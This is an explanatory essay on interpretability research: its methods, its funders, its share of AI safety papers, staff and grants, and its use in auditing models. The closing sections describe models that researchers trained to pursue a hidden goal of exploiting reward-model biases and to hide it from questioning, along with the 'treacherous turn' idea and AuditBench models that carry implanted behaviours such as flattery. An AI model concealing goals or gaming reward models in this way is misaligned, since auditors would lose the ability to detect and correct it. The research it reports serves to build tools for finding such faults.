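# Why interpretability became the AI safety research that funders and AI companies found easiest to back

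## What interpretability is, who pays for it, and how to judge their reasons

Interpretability research explains why an AI model behaves as it does, mainly by studying the computation inside it. It is part of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies, philanthropies and governments have all backed it since about 2020. They may have done so because it looked likely to reduce the risks from AI, or because it suited them in other ways. Judging their reasons requires knowing what the research consists of and what each backer wanted from it.

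### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on is its activation. Engineers choose the number of layers and the training data, but a training algorithm sets the weights. It starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over and over, as it processes many examples, so that the network gives better outputs. A large model has billions of weights, and nothing in the training procedure assigns a meaning to any of them.

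In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but nobody can explain precisely why a language model summarising a financial document chose one word over another. Chris Olah (2021), in *Interpretability*, compares a model's weights to the assembly instructions of a complex computer program. Someone with only those instructions can run and test the program but cannot review it the way engineers review readable code, and so may miss faults that nobody thought to test for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to turn the weights back into algorithms a person can follow.

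### Features, circuits and superposition in a toy network

The basic vocabulary of interpretability comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and proposed that its basic units are features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a wheel, that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations (a weighted mix of neurons). A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation.

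One of their circuits detects cars. In a toy version, one neuron has activation 1 when there is a wheel at the bottom of the picture, and another has activation 1 when there is a window at the top. A third neuron adds the two activations, subtracts 1, and replaces anything negative with zero, so it outputs 1 when both parts are present and 0 otherwise. These three features and the weights between them make up a circuit for "car". The real circuit, in InceptionV1, works on the same principle. The weights from a wheel detector to the car detector are positive only at the bottom of the car detector's input area, because cars have their wheels at the bottom.

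Olah and colleagues found that in the layer after the car detector, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs, rather than giving cars their own neuron. They called this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has neurons, so single neurons represent several of them.

The toy example shows how that is possible. Suppose the next layer has only two neurons, A and B, to carry three features. For simplicity, activations can be negative.

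| Feature present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a sheet of paper these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. An activation of −0.5 on neuron A could mean a dog or a cat, so telling them apart takes both neurons. To read off a feature, multiply the two activations by that feature's two numbers and add the results. A picture of a car then scores 1 for car and −0.5 for each of the others, and discarding negative scores leaves the right answer. A picture with a car and a dog scores 0.5 for both, which is weaker but still correct. A picture with all three gives activations of zero, exactly like an empty picture, so this method works only when few features are present at once. Real layers have room for far more features than this one, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially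 with the number of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes a layer's activations, passes them through a wider middle layer, and tries to rebuild the original activations from the result. In the toy it would turn two numbers into three and back into two. Training penalises two things, the error in the rebuilt copy and the total activity of the middle layer:

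penalty = (error in the copy)² + λ × (sum of the middle layer's activations)

The constant λ sets how much the second part counts. The autoencoder then does best by rebuilding a picture of a car with one middle unit on and the other two off, so each unit tends to represent one feature. It isn't given labels such as "car". People have to name each unit afterwards by looking at which pictures switch it on, and researchers now hand much of that naming to other AI models. Amodei says Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and he thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. The method also assumes, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) spells out, that every set of activations breaks down into a few features in only one way. This assumption fails for the picture with a car, a dog and a cat.

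A probe is a cruder tool, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. In the toy example, they would collect a thousand pictures, label each one "car" or "no car", record A and B for each, and fit a rule. The rule "car if A is above 0.25" would fail only on the crowded picture. A probe takes few resources to train, but the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. It also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats probes as useful clues and reserves the term "mechanistic explanation" for work that adds causal tests, such as changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

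Even the founding examples are still in dispute. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and in a 2020 article Olah and colleagues firmly denied that a subtle shared property explained it. Nick Cammarata, the article's second author, now argues that the neuron responds to a V shape common to the cats and the cars, and that much of what looks tangled in networks has been misread in the same way, as the news site Newsroom America reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

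### Who pays, and with what

AI companies support interpretability mostly with salaries and computing power. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, spread over four years, and it listed automated interpretability among the new team's methods. OpenAI did not specify how much of the 20% was for interpretability. Anthropic has also invested in the interpretability start-up Goodfire, where Cammarata works, and in November 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

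Philanthropies pay through grants. The most important here is Open Philanthropy, which announced on 18 November 2025 that it had become Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. A typical interpretability grant is modest by company standards. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, to cover research, course materials and a mentorship programme. Philanthropic and company backers overlap a little, since Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round.

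Governments pay for interpretability through research programmes, and they can also pay as customers. The White House's AI Action Plan advised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA to prioritise interpretability, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). This advice endorses the work but commits no particular sum. A policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, lists further measures a government could take, including prizes, tax credits, joint research agreements and a preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing.

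The main dates are these:

- **10 March 2020:** *Zoom In* opens the Circuits articles, by a team at OpenAI.
- **Beginning of 2021:** Anthropic's founders start the company.
- **October 2021:** Open Philanthropy calls for research proposals, with interpretability as one of four directions.
- **2023:** interpretability teams spread among the large companies.
- **23 July 2025:** the White House publishes its AI Action Plan.

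The 2023 entry is the least precise, because OpenAI already had its interpretability team in 2020 and Anthropic had interpretability researchers from the start. Around 2023, the work became a standing part of safety strategy elsewhere too. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) listed it as one of their team's three "big bets" of the previous eighteen months.

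### Strategic reasons, convenience reasons and four tests

Backers have given many reasons for these choices, which can be divided into strategic reasons and convenience reasons. A strategic reason supports backing the research only if the research would reduce risk. One example is that it might reveal that a model is lying. A convenience reason would make the research attractive to a backer even if it did not reduce risk. Examples include papers in good journals, easier recruiting and a product that customers will pay for. A foundation does nothing wrong by funding safety work that also has these benefits. It becomes a problem when backers choose what to fund because of the benefits while everyone believes they chose it for safety.

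The same reason for funding interpretability can be both strategic and practical. In 2021, Olah recommended that beginners study new features and circuits, partly because the research risk was low, since they could reliably find something new and get a fairly interesting result. A funder who believes that each explained circuit brings full understanding closer has a strategic reason to value that reliability, but a funder who soon needs results to show the board will value it even without that belief.

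Four tests help to tell which kind of reason was at work:

1. Did the backer state the reason before spending the money?
2. Did the backer say what would count as failure?
3. Did support move when the evidence moved?
4. Would the same attraction appeal to the backer if the safety value were zero?

The first test detects rationalisation by checking whether a funder gave its reason before it spent the money. Anthropic does well on this test. When Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million, it said the money would partly fund tools for making large models more interpretable, under the general aim of safer systems, so it cannot have thought of this reason later to justify the spending. But a funding announcement is also an advertisement, so an early date shows only that the reason was available when the company made its decision.

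The second is hard for philanthropies. Coefficient Giving can measure lead to check whether a programme against lead poisoning is working. Where the goal is a lower probability of catastrophe, it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking grants against each other. It would be unfair to ask such a funder for a measured drop in risk, but it is fair to ask which intermediate result would have disappointed it. Olah partly answered that question in 2021, when he asked for methods that would not need vastly more resources as models grew, though he set no deadline.

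For the third test, the evidence must first reach the backer. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the 2021 call for Open Philanthropy, required a three-page progress report from every grantee every six months, which at least gave the funder something to react to. A backer can react by changing the work it supports or how much it spends, and the test has to cover both. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's team had turned from trying to decompose models fully towards safety work that would be useful within about eighteen months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar turn by Google DeepMind's team. Both teams changed their work, but whether their employers changed their spending is a separate question.

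The fourth test is a thought experiment, so nobody can run it directly. The closest evidence would be that people with no interest in catastrophic risk would buy interpretability. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to sell it in industries where an explanation for a decision is worth money, and a bank that has to explain its mortgage decisions would want the tool anyway. A yes on this test shows that a convenience reason existed, but not that it was why anyone backed the research.

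An invented case shows how the tests can give different results. A foundation grants a university laboratory $700,000 over two years to train sparse autoencoders on a language model and find features that are active when the model lies. Before paying, the programme officer records two reasons for the grant, that the tool might expose lying models and that the laboratory publishes reliably. She also sets two requirements for the end of the first year. The autoencoder must detect more planted lies than an ordinary probe, and the laboratory must have published two papers. At the end of that year, the laboratory has published both papers, but the autoencoder detects only 60 of 100 planted lies while the probe detects 85, with equal numbers of false alarms. The foundation renews the grant in full. In its annual report, it praises the papers and, for the first time, the four students the project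 trained.

| Reason | Stated before? | Failure defined? | Support moved with evidence? | Appeals at zero safety value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing models that lie | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reliable papers | Yes | Yes | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Training students | No | No | Cannot tell | Yes |

The first two tests show that the students were an afterthought, but they cannot separate the lie detector from the papers, because the officer was equally careful about both. The third test can. The lie detector fell short of its required standard and the foundation kept funding the work, so it probably had another reason for the grant, and the papers are the obvious candidate. The test cannot confirm this, since the laboratory never failed to publish and nobody knows what the foundation would have done if it had. The answers in the last column also apply only to this backer. A company that sells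 a chatbot would want to catch the chatbot's lies to keep its customers, whatever it thought about catastrophe.

If the autoencoder had caught only 20 lies at the six-month report and 60 at twelve, the officer could reasonably have renewed because of the improvement, even though the tool had missed its target. The verdict would then depend on whether she set a new target for the second year and what she did if the laboratory missed that one too.

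## How large interpretability's share of AI safety research is

Interpretability makes up about a quarter of published AI safety research, and between an eighth and a fifth of the people employed at AI safety organisations work on it. Its share of philanthropic grants appears to be much smaller, but the largest funder gives no breakdown that would confirm this. The shares differ partly because each reflects the decisions of different backers. Reviewers decide which papers a conference accepts, companies employ many of the researchers, and foundations and governments make the grants.

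### Conference papers

The leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026, of which 2,328, or 4.2%, were about AI safety. That count comes from a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which read every title and abstract, identified the safety papers and assigned each one of 17 subjects.

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
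| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (withstanding hostile inputs) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people struggle to check) | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| AI control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Nine other subjects | 231 | 10% |

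The conferences accepted 24 interpretability papers for every paper on agent foundations, and 73 for every paper on AI control. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on goal-directed agents, mostly without experiments on current models. AI control is research on getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its supervisors.

Interpretability's first place depends on how the papers are divided into subjects. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all deal with attacks on a model or misuse of it. Counted as one subject, they would have 783 papers, or 34%, and interpretability would come second. Interpretability's share also depends on what counts as safety research. Explainable AI, an older field that tries to give users reasons for a model's outputs, was put in a separate class with truthfulness and reliability, outside safety. Many of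 its papers would count as interpretability under a broad definition, and including them would raise interpretability's share. The 28% figure is reasonable for one sensible way of sorting the papers, but other sensible ways would give a different figure.

The count also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. This probably explains some of control's tiny total. The count also misses some of the best-known interpretability work, such as *Zoom In*, which appeared in the online journal Distill.

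A hand-compiled list gives a rough check. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links, including blog posts, by research agenda. Under *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, its online edition lists 33 papers on reverse engineering models, 11 on detecting lies and deception, and 9 on extracting what a model knows but does not reveal. By comparison, it lists 18 on making models forget dangerous knowledge and 12 on using existing models to align others. Interpretability is therefore also prominent outside the conferences. However, Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and acknowledges that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody can already write a paper on. That would tend to favour interpretability over theory.

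Preprints show whether the share has been rising. A keyword search of the preprint server arXiv for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing finds 69 papers from 2021 and 657 from 2025 (by coincidence, the same number as the conference total). A search for AI safety phrases in general finds 351 and 3,813. Dividing one by the other gives these ratios:

| Year | Interpretability preprints | AI safety preprints | Ratio |
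|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

The two searches use different phrases, so the larger total may be missing some interpretability papers and the ratio is only approximate. Interpretability and AI safety as a whole both grew about tenfold in four years, so there is no sign here that interpretability has been crowding out the rest of the field. Preprints on training models from human preferences grew far faster, from 25 to 1,777, as that method became a standard part of building commercial chatbots. At the conferences, however, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023 to become the largest safety subject.

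Most of the people writing these papers seem to have had little to do with the organised safety field. A search of affiliations and acknowledgements found links to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder in about 600 of the 2,328 papers. The share fell from 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and could miss a credit deep in an appendix. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, about one in twenty, which is more than any other philanthropic funder. The next, the Long-Term Future Fund, is credited in 10.

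Interpretability can therefore be called the easiest safety research to back at academic venues, at least in the sense that it fills more of the programme than any other safety subject. It seems to have reached that position largely without funding from safety funders. This does not show that reviewers prefer it. Nobody has counted the rejected papers by subject, and interpretability may lead simply because more people submit papers on it.

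### Company papers and staff

The fullest count of companies' safety papers is two years old. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, and searched arXiv for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They read each title and abstract, placed the paper in the single category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

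Of the 80 papers found, 31 (39%) were about improving human feedback and 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability. Another 10 were about robustness, and 9 were about safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. None were about control. Interpretability was therefore a clear second at these companies, behind human feedback research, which also made their chatbots more helpful.

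Anthropic wrote most of the 19 interpretability papers, though the exact number is uncertain. An error in the code had left some papers out of the first version of the study. Delaney and colleagues corrected the totals, but they still credit Anthropic with "12 out of the 17" interpretability papers, which seems to be a figure from the first version. If the correction only added papers, Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of the 19, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI together wrote between five and seven in 31 months, too few to show enthusiasm across the industry.

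The 24% may also overstate how much of the companies' actual work was interpretability. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company can publish interpretability research with little worry, whereas a paper on robustness, or defending models against attack, may help attackers. Companies are therefore more likely to keep robustness research internal, where a count of papers would miss it.

By 2025 interpretability was less of an Anthropic speciality. Arb Research lists an interpretability team at all three companies. It also selects 14 pieces of Google DeepMind's safety work from that year. Judging by their titles, three are clearly about interpretability, and two others, on steering a model through its activations and on testing a deception detector, might also count. Interpretability's share of the selection is therefore between 21% and 36%, similar to the earlier figure for all three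 companies, though the selection was not meant to be complete.

Staff numbers are harder to determine. The most detailed list dates from September 2025 and covers about 70 technical safety organisations, with 620 full-time staff at those still active. Its compiler found the organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, estimated each one's staff from its website, and gave each organisation a single label.

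| Label | Active staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General technical safety research | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Language model safety | 82 | 13% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |

The 122 people under interpretability make up just under 20% of the total of 620. Anthropic has 40 of them, Goodfire 29, the research laboratory Transluce 15, David Bau's group at Northeastern University 12, and the research organisation Timaeus 8. The other 18 are at five smaller groups.

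Labelling whole organisations distorts the 20% estimate. Anthropic's 40 people all count as interpretability researchers, but Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and only one is called Interpretability. If none of the 40 did interpretability research, the share would fall to 82 ÷ 620, or 13%. The 40 may instead be the interpretability team alone. In that case the numerator is right, but the total omits the other twelve teams, so 20% is still too high.

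Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's 30 people count as general research and OpenAI's 15 as language model safety, so the interpretability count leaves out those companies' interpretability teams. If interpretability's share of the safety staff at all three companies matched its 24% share of their papers, about 20 of their 85 people would work on it. Adding them to the other 82 gives 102, or 16% of the total. This is only a plausible middle value, because papers are a poor guide to headcount.

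The total is doubtful. The list misses many academics and Chinese groups, and it includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, but a member of the center put its technical safety staff at about 18. Including the teams that fine-tune commercial models to behave as intended would change the total much more. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do this work "in some sense", and adding 500 would cut interpretability's share from 20% to 11%. Whether they belong in the total depends on whether making a chatbot follow instructions counts as safety research or ordinary product development, and people in the field disagree about that.

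Whichever total is right, more than half of the 122 people counted under interpretability work for two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire, so the staff count mostly adds to the evidence about companies. It fits the view that companies have found interpretability easy to back, Anthropic far more than the others. But research on human feedback produced over 50% more papers than interpretability did, so the staff count does not show that interpretability is the companies' first choice.

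How much the companies spend on interpretability is unknown, because their public figures do not separate its salaries or computing from the rest of their research. Arb Research puts safety staff at under 5% of employees at each of five large AI companies, which limits the size of interpretability teams but doesn't show their budgets. As a rough estimate, if 20 of Anthropic's 40 people work on interpretability and each costs $300,000 a year, probably a low figure for the industry, the team would cost $6 million a year before computing. Outside investors have put in larger sums, including $50 million in one funding round for Goodfire. Philanthropic grants for interpretability are small by comparison.

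### Grants

Open Philanthropy's early support for interpretability was similar to its support for related research areas. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients who would share $14.46 million, chosen through a call for proposals that Beckstead and Bergal ran. Six recipients, including Bau, were in the interpretability group, while human feedback and truthful AI had seven each. The announcement didn't give individual amounts, but an equal split among recipients would put about $3.6 million into interpretability.

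By 2024 the balance had changed. Open Philanthropy's grants database listed about $28 million for technical AI safety that year, of which 68%, roughly $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, leaving about $9 million for everything else. Two of that year's grants were explicitly for interpretability. Open Philanthropy gave Bau's group $1,095,017 over two years (*Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024*, 2024) and awarded Atticus Geiger's research group the $737,000 in September.

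Together these come to $1.83 million, or 6–7% of the $28 million. Other tallies of the foundation's technical safety giving for 2024 reach $50 million, which would lower the share to about 4%. Both percentages are minimums, because a grant for an organisation's general costs can fund interpretability without being labelled as such. Interpretability's share is much larger if grants for evaluations are excluded, at about a fifth of the remaining $9 million.

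A broader compilation from 2026 seems at first to show that funders almost ignored interpretability. It covers 79 grants and government programmes worth $764 million, going back to the field's beginnings, and only $1.04 million of that is for interpretability. It also compares each subject's money with the attention researchers give it, using this ratio:

attention ratio = (preprints on the subject) ÷ (preprints per dollar across the field × dollars for the subject)

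Interpretability had about 37 times as many preprints as a subject with its funding would usually have, the highest ratio of any subject.

That score depends on the $1.04 million, which is much too low. The grant to Bau's group in 2024 is larger than that by itself. Open Philanthropy's own records show at least eight grants specifically for interpretability:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
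| EleutherAI | Research led by Nora Belrose, over four years | $2,642,273 |
| Northeastern University | Bau's research, from 2024 | $1,095,017 |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | Research led by Geiger, teaching and mentoring | $737,000 |
| Northeastern University | Bau's research, from November 2022 | $562,128 |
| Leap Labs | Methods that work on any kind of model | $230,000 |
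| Northeastern University | A postdoctoral researcher, from September 2023 | $116,072 |
| Neel Nanda | Independent research | $70,000 |
| FAR AI | Research with Alex Tamkin | $50,000 |
| **Total** | | **$5,502,490** |

The largest of these is the grant Open Philanthropy recommended to EleutherAI, an open research group, so that Belrose could hire a team. The 2025 staff list puts EleutherAI's five people under language model safety rather than interpretability, which again shows how much labels matter. The smaller grants mostly backed individuals or single projects. They include the grants described in Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs Interpretability Research* and *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023), the $70,000 it gave to support Nanda before he joined Google DeepMind, and the $50,000 it recommended for FAR AI, a safety research organisation.

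Replacing $1.04 million with $5.5 million lowers the attention ratio from 37 to about 7. A broader definition of interpretability lowers it further. Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus $1,557,000 for operating expenses. Timaeus uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how training data and a model's design shape what the model becomes, which only some people would call interpretability. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* also records a gift of $743,500 in April 2025 for research at Stanford University under Chris Potts. Including both amounts raises the philanthropic total to $7.8 million and lowers the ratio to about 5.

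The US government's National Science Foundation (NSF) also awarded $9 million to Northeastern University for a national platform on which researchers can examine the internal computations of large language models. This award is larger than all the philanthropic grants above combined, and including it brings the ratio to a little over 2.

On these figures, interpretability's share of papers is still somewhere between 2 and 7 times its share of grant money. Even that range is uncertain, because a compilation that missed most of the interpretability grants may well have missed grants for other subjects too, and correcting only the interpretability figure would then overstate its share of funding. The safest conclusion is that interpretability has attracted more papers per grant dollar than most safety research, possibly because academics and companies pay for so much of it by other means.

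In the same compilation's rough comparison across all of AI safety, philanthropies account for about $415 million of the $764 million and governments for about $339 million, most of it since 2023. The largest government entries are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, with $159 million, and ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, with $74 million. Several of these figures are announced budgets, so actual spending may be lower. Most of the money went to evaluations, robustness and building the field, and there is no sign that interpretability got a large part.

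Governments no longer appear to be overtaking philanthropy as the main source of safety funding, as they did for a while after 2023. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The August commitments exceed the compilation's total for government funding. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion for 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the foundation's total AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, against $60 million for the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy.

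So the philanthropic share now depends almost entirely on Coefficient Giving, which does not split its published totals by research area. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Interpretability would have received about $10 million of that if its share was the same 6% or 7% as in 2024, or nearly $40 million if its share was a quarter, as in conference papers.

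The best clue to the foundation's preferences is its call for proposals from early that year, when it was still called Open Philanthropy and planned to spend about $40 million. It wanted to fund interpretability but was keener on other research. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, and seven of them, a third of the total, came under "model transparency". The foundation starred eight areas as favourites, but only one was a transparency area, applying knowledge of a model's internals to realistic tasks. It starred four of the five areas in the group on attacking and stress-testing models. It also warned applicants that the bar would be high for one of the transparency areas, designing more transparent models from scratch.

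The foundation still made a lot of interpretability grants. One grantmaker on the technical team, a former theorist, funded dozens of projects in interpretability and theory in about a year. A colleague thought the foundation would have funded fewer without someone who knew those subjects well. The number of grants in an area may therefore depend on who is on the staff as well as on the foundation's view of the research.

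The biggest grants have gone to work other than interpretability. Coefficient Giving highlights $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is best known for AI control; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Redwood's grant is nearly thirteen times the total of the eight interpretability grants, although there were 9 conference papers on control and 657 on interpretability.

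If "easiest to back" means receiving most of the money, the evidence suggests that interpretability was not the easiest research for philanthropies to back. The evidence is consistent with the weaker claim that a foundation could readily find interpretability projects to support with a few hundred thousand dollars and could later renew that support, as with Bau's group.

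## Finding hidden goals by looking inside the model

When Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability proposals in 2021, it said that auditors might one day use the research to catch dangerous faults that testing misses. The most worrying fault of this kind is a hidden goal, an objective that a model pursues but does not reveal in ordinary testing. Researchers can now test whether interpretability helps auditors find hidden goals by building models that have them and letting auditors search.

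### The argument from code review

Olah wrote the interpretability part of the call, and he starts by distinguishing known from unknown safety problems. Developers can predict a known problem, or easily see it in the model's behaviour, so tests will find it and human feedback will probably fix it. Nobody thinks to test for an unknown problem or give feedback against it.

A model may also behave well only in the conditions of its training. In the extreme case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", a model detects that it is in training, behaves well until training ends, and then pursues other goals. Bostrom pointed out that friendly and unfriendly AI systems would both behave well in a test if that was how to get released. If 5 in every 100 models have a dangerous hidden goal and all 100 pass the test, a model that passes still has a 5% chance of having such a goal,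 so the result doesn't help developers identify the dangerous models.

Olah ends his argument with a comparison to code review. If reverse engineering made networks readable, an auditor could find faults like these without having to guess them in advance.

That last step was the least certain. In 2021 the largest reverse-engineered circuit had about 50,000 parameters, and researchers had explained about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, the image network they understood best. Olah's main evidence that such work could reveal surprises came from CLIP, a model that links images with text. Researchers had found neurons in it for religion, age, pregnancy and mental health, among other things, and could see that a neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. This was a real discovery, because most checks for bias cover only a few categories, such as race and gender.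 But nobody had trained CLIP to conceal its biases, so they were easier to find than a hidden goal would be.

Olah also described what an auditor might look for. A model deceives its users in a weak sense if it internally represents a statement as false but produces it anyway. The deception is stronger if the model also represents another person in the conversation and aims to persuade that person that the statement is true. He imagined researchers finding that 0.1% of a language model handled all its social reasoning, so that any attempt to mislead people would have to involve that part.

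Superposition would make this kind of audit harder. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor will recognise the bias. If a neuron for wheels, females and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the auditor can't tell what the connection means.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models from human feedback, argued in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021) that even partial success would be valuable. He feared that a powerful AI would deliberately do something destructive that nobody wanted. With a fairly complete account of the model's thinking, developers could see whether it was behaving well only because people were watching. A less complete account might still give them a warning, and some evidence about how models will behave in new situations, though he wasn't sure that people would act on the warning.

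Christiano also proposed a demanding test of understanding, in which researchers replace part of a network with a handwritten algorithm and check whether the network still works as well. Circuits researchers had tried this with the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1. Switching those neurons off reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and a handwritten substitute recovered about half of that drop. Christiano thought this was the right kind of experiment but considered the result preliminary, and he suspected that curve detectors were among the easiest neurons to explain.

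### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment much closer to the case Olah had in mind. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate. The goal was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Because of these biases, reward models give high scores to some things people don't want.

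Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original researchers implanted the goal:

1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit the biases, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want.
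3. They trained it to resist questions designed to make it reveal the goal.

Secrecy was part of the goal, because one of the supposed biases was a very low score for any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. A model that exploited this bias would not reveal the others. The researchers also left five biases out of the second stage. A model that exploited those five as well had probably learned a general goal rather than a list of habits, and the model in the replication did exploit them.

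*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) counts three of the four teams as successful. People can therefore uncover a goal that developers have trained a model to hide, at least in a case like this one. It is less clear how much interpretability contributed. The original researchers audited the model with a sparse autoencoder, but they had trained the autoencoder on the same invented documents as the model, an advantage that an outside auditor would usually lack.

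The model also leaked information about its goal, and anyone who could enter raw text might have found it. The model had learned not to reveal its goal when answering as an assistant, so the researchers had it write other kinds of text. When they asked it to produce the user's next message, it revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. When they asked it to continue a passage describing the assistant in the third person, it did so in 11.4%. At the higher rate, 25 independent samples would give a 95% chance of at least one leak. At the lower rate it would take about 250, which still takes little compute. It was possible to find this hidden goal from text alone, though an auditor would have to recognise the leak and work out what it meant.

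The hidden goal was harder to find in the replication, which used the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. After the third stage of training, both tricks almost stopped working. Sheshadri and colleagues then used an ordinary sparse autoencoder, not trained on the invented documents, and found a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, such as when it recommended a film for no reason or wrote numbers with unnecessary decimal places.

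This is better evidence for Olah's argument than the original game, because the model's internals still contained a clue when its text no longer did. However, the researchers already knew the goal when they looked. In the original Llama model, the same feature was mostly active on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have overlooked it. The researchers were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the goal.

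### Comparing tools on many hidden behaviours

Games with human auditors are a poor way to compare tools, because each person can play only once before learning the answer and auditors differ in skill. Anthropic therefore gave the job to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could question the model from the original game, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings.

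Interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. In one successful investigation, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model confirmed the suspicion by telling it to pack bottled water. The agent's success rates may be too high, though, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop it.

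In AuditBench, a broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russian interests and opposition to AI regulation. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it or example conversations showing it. They then trained one version of each model not to confess with a milder method and another with a stronger one, which made 56 models in all. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

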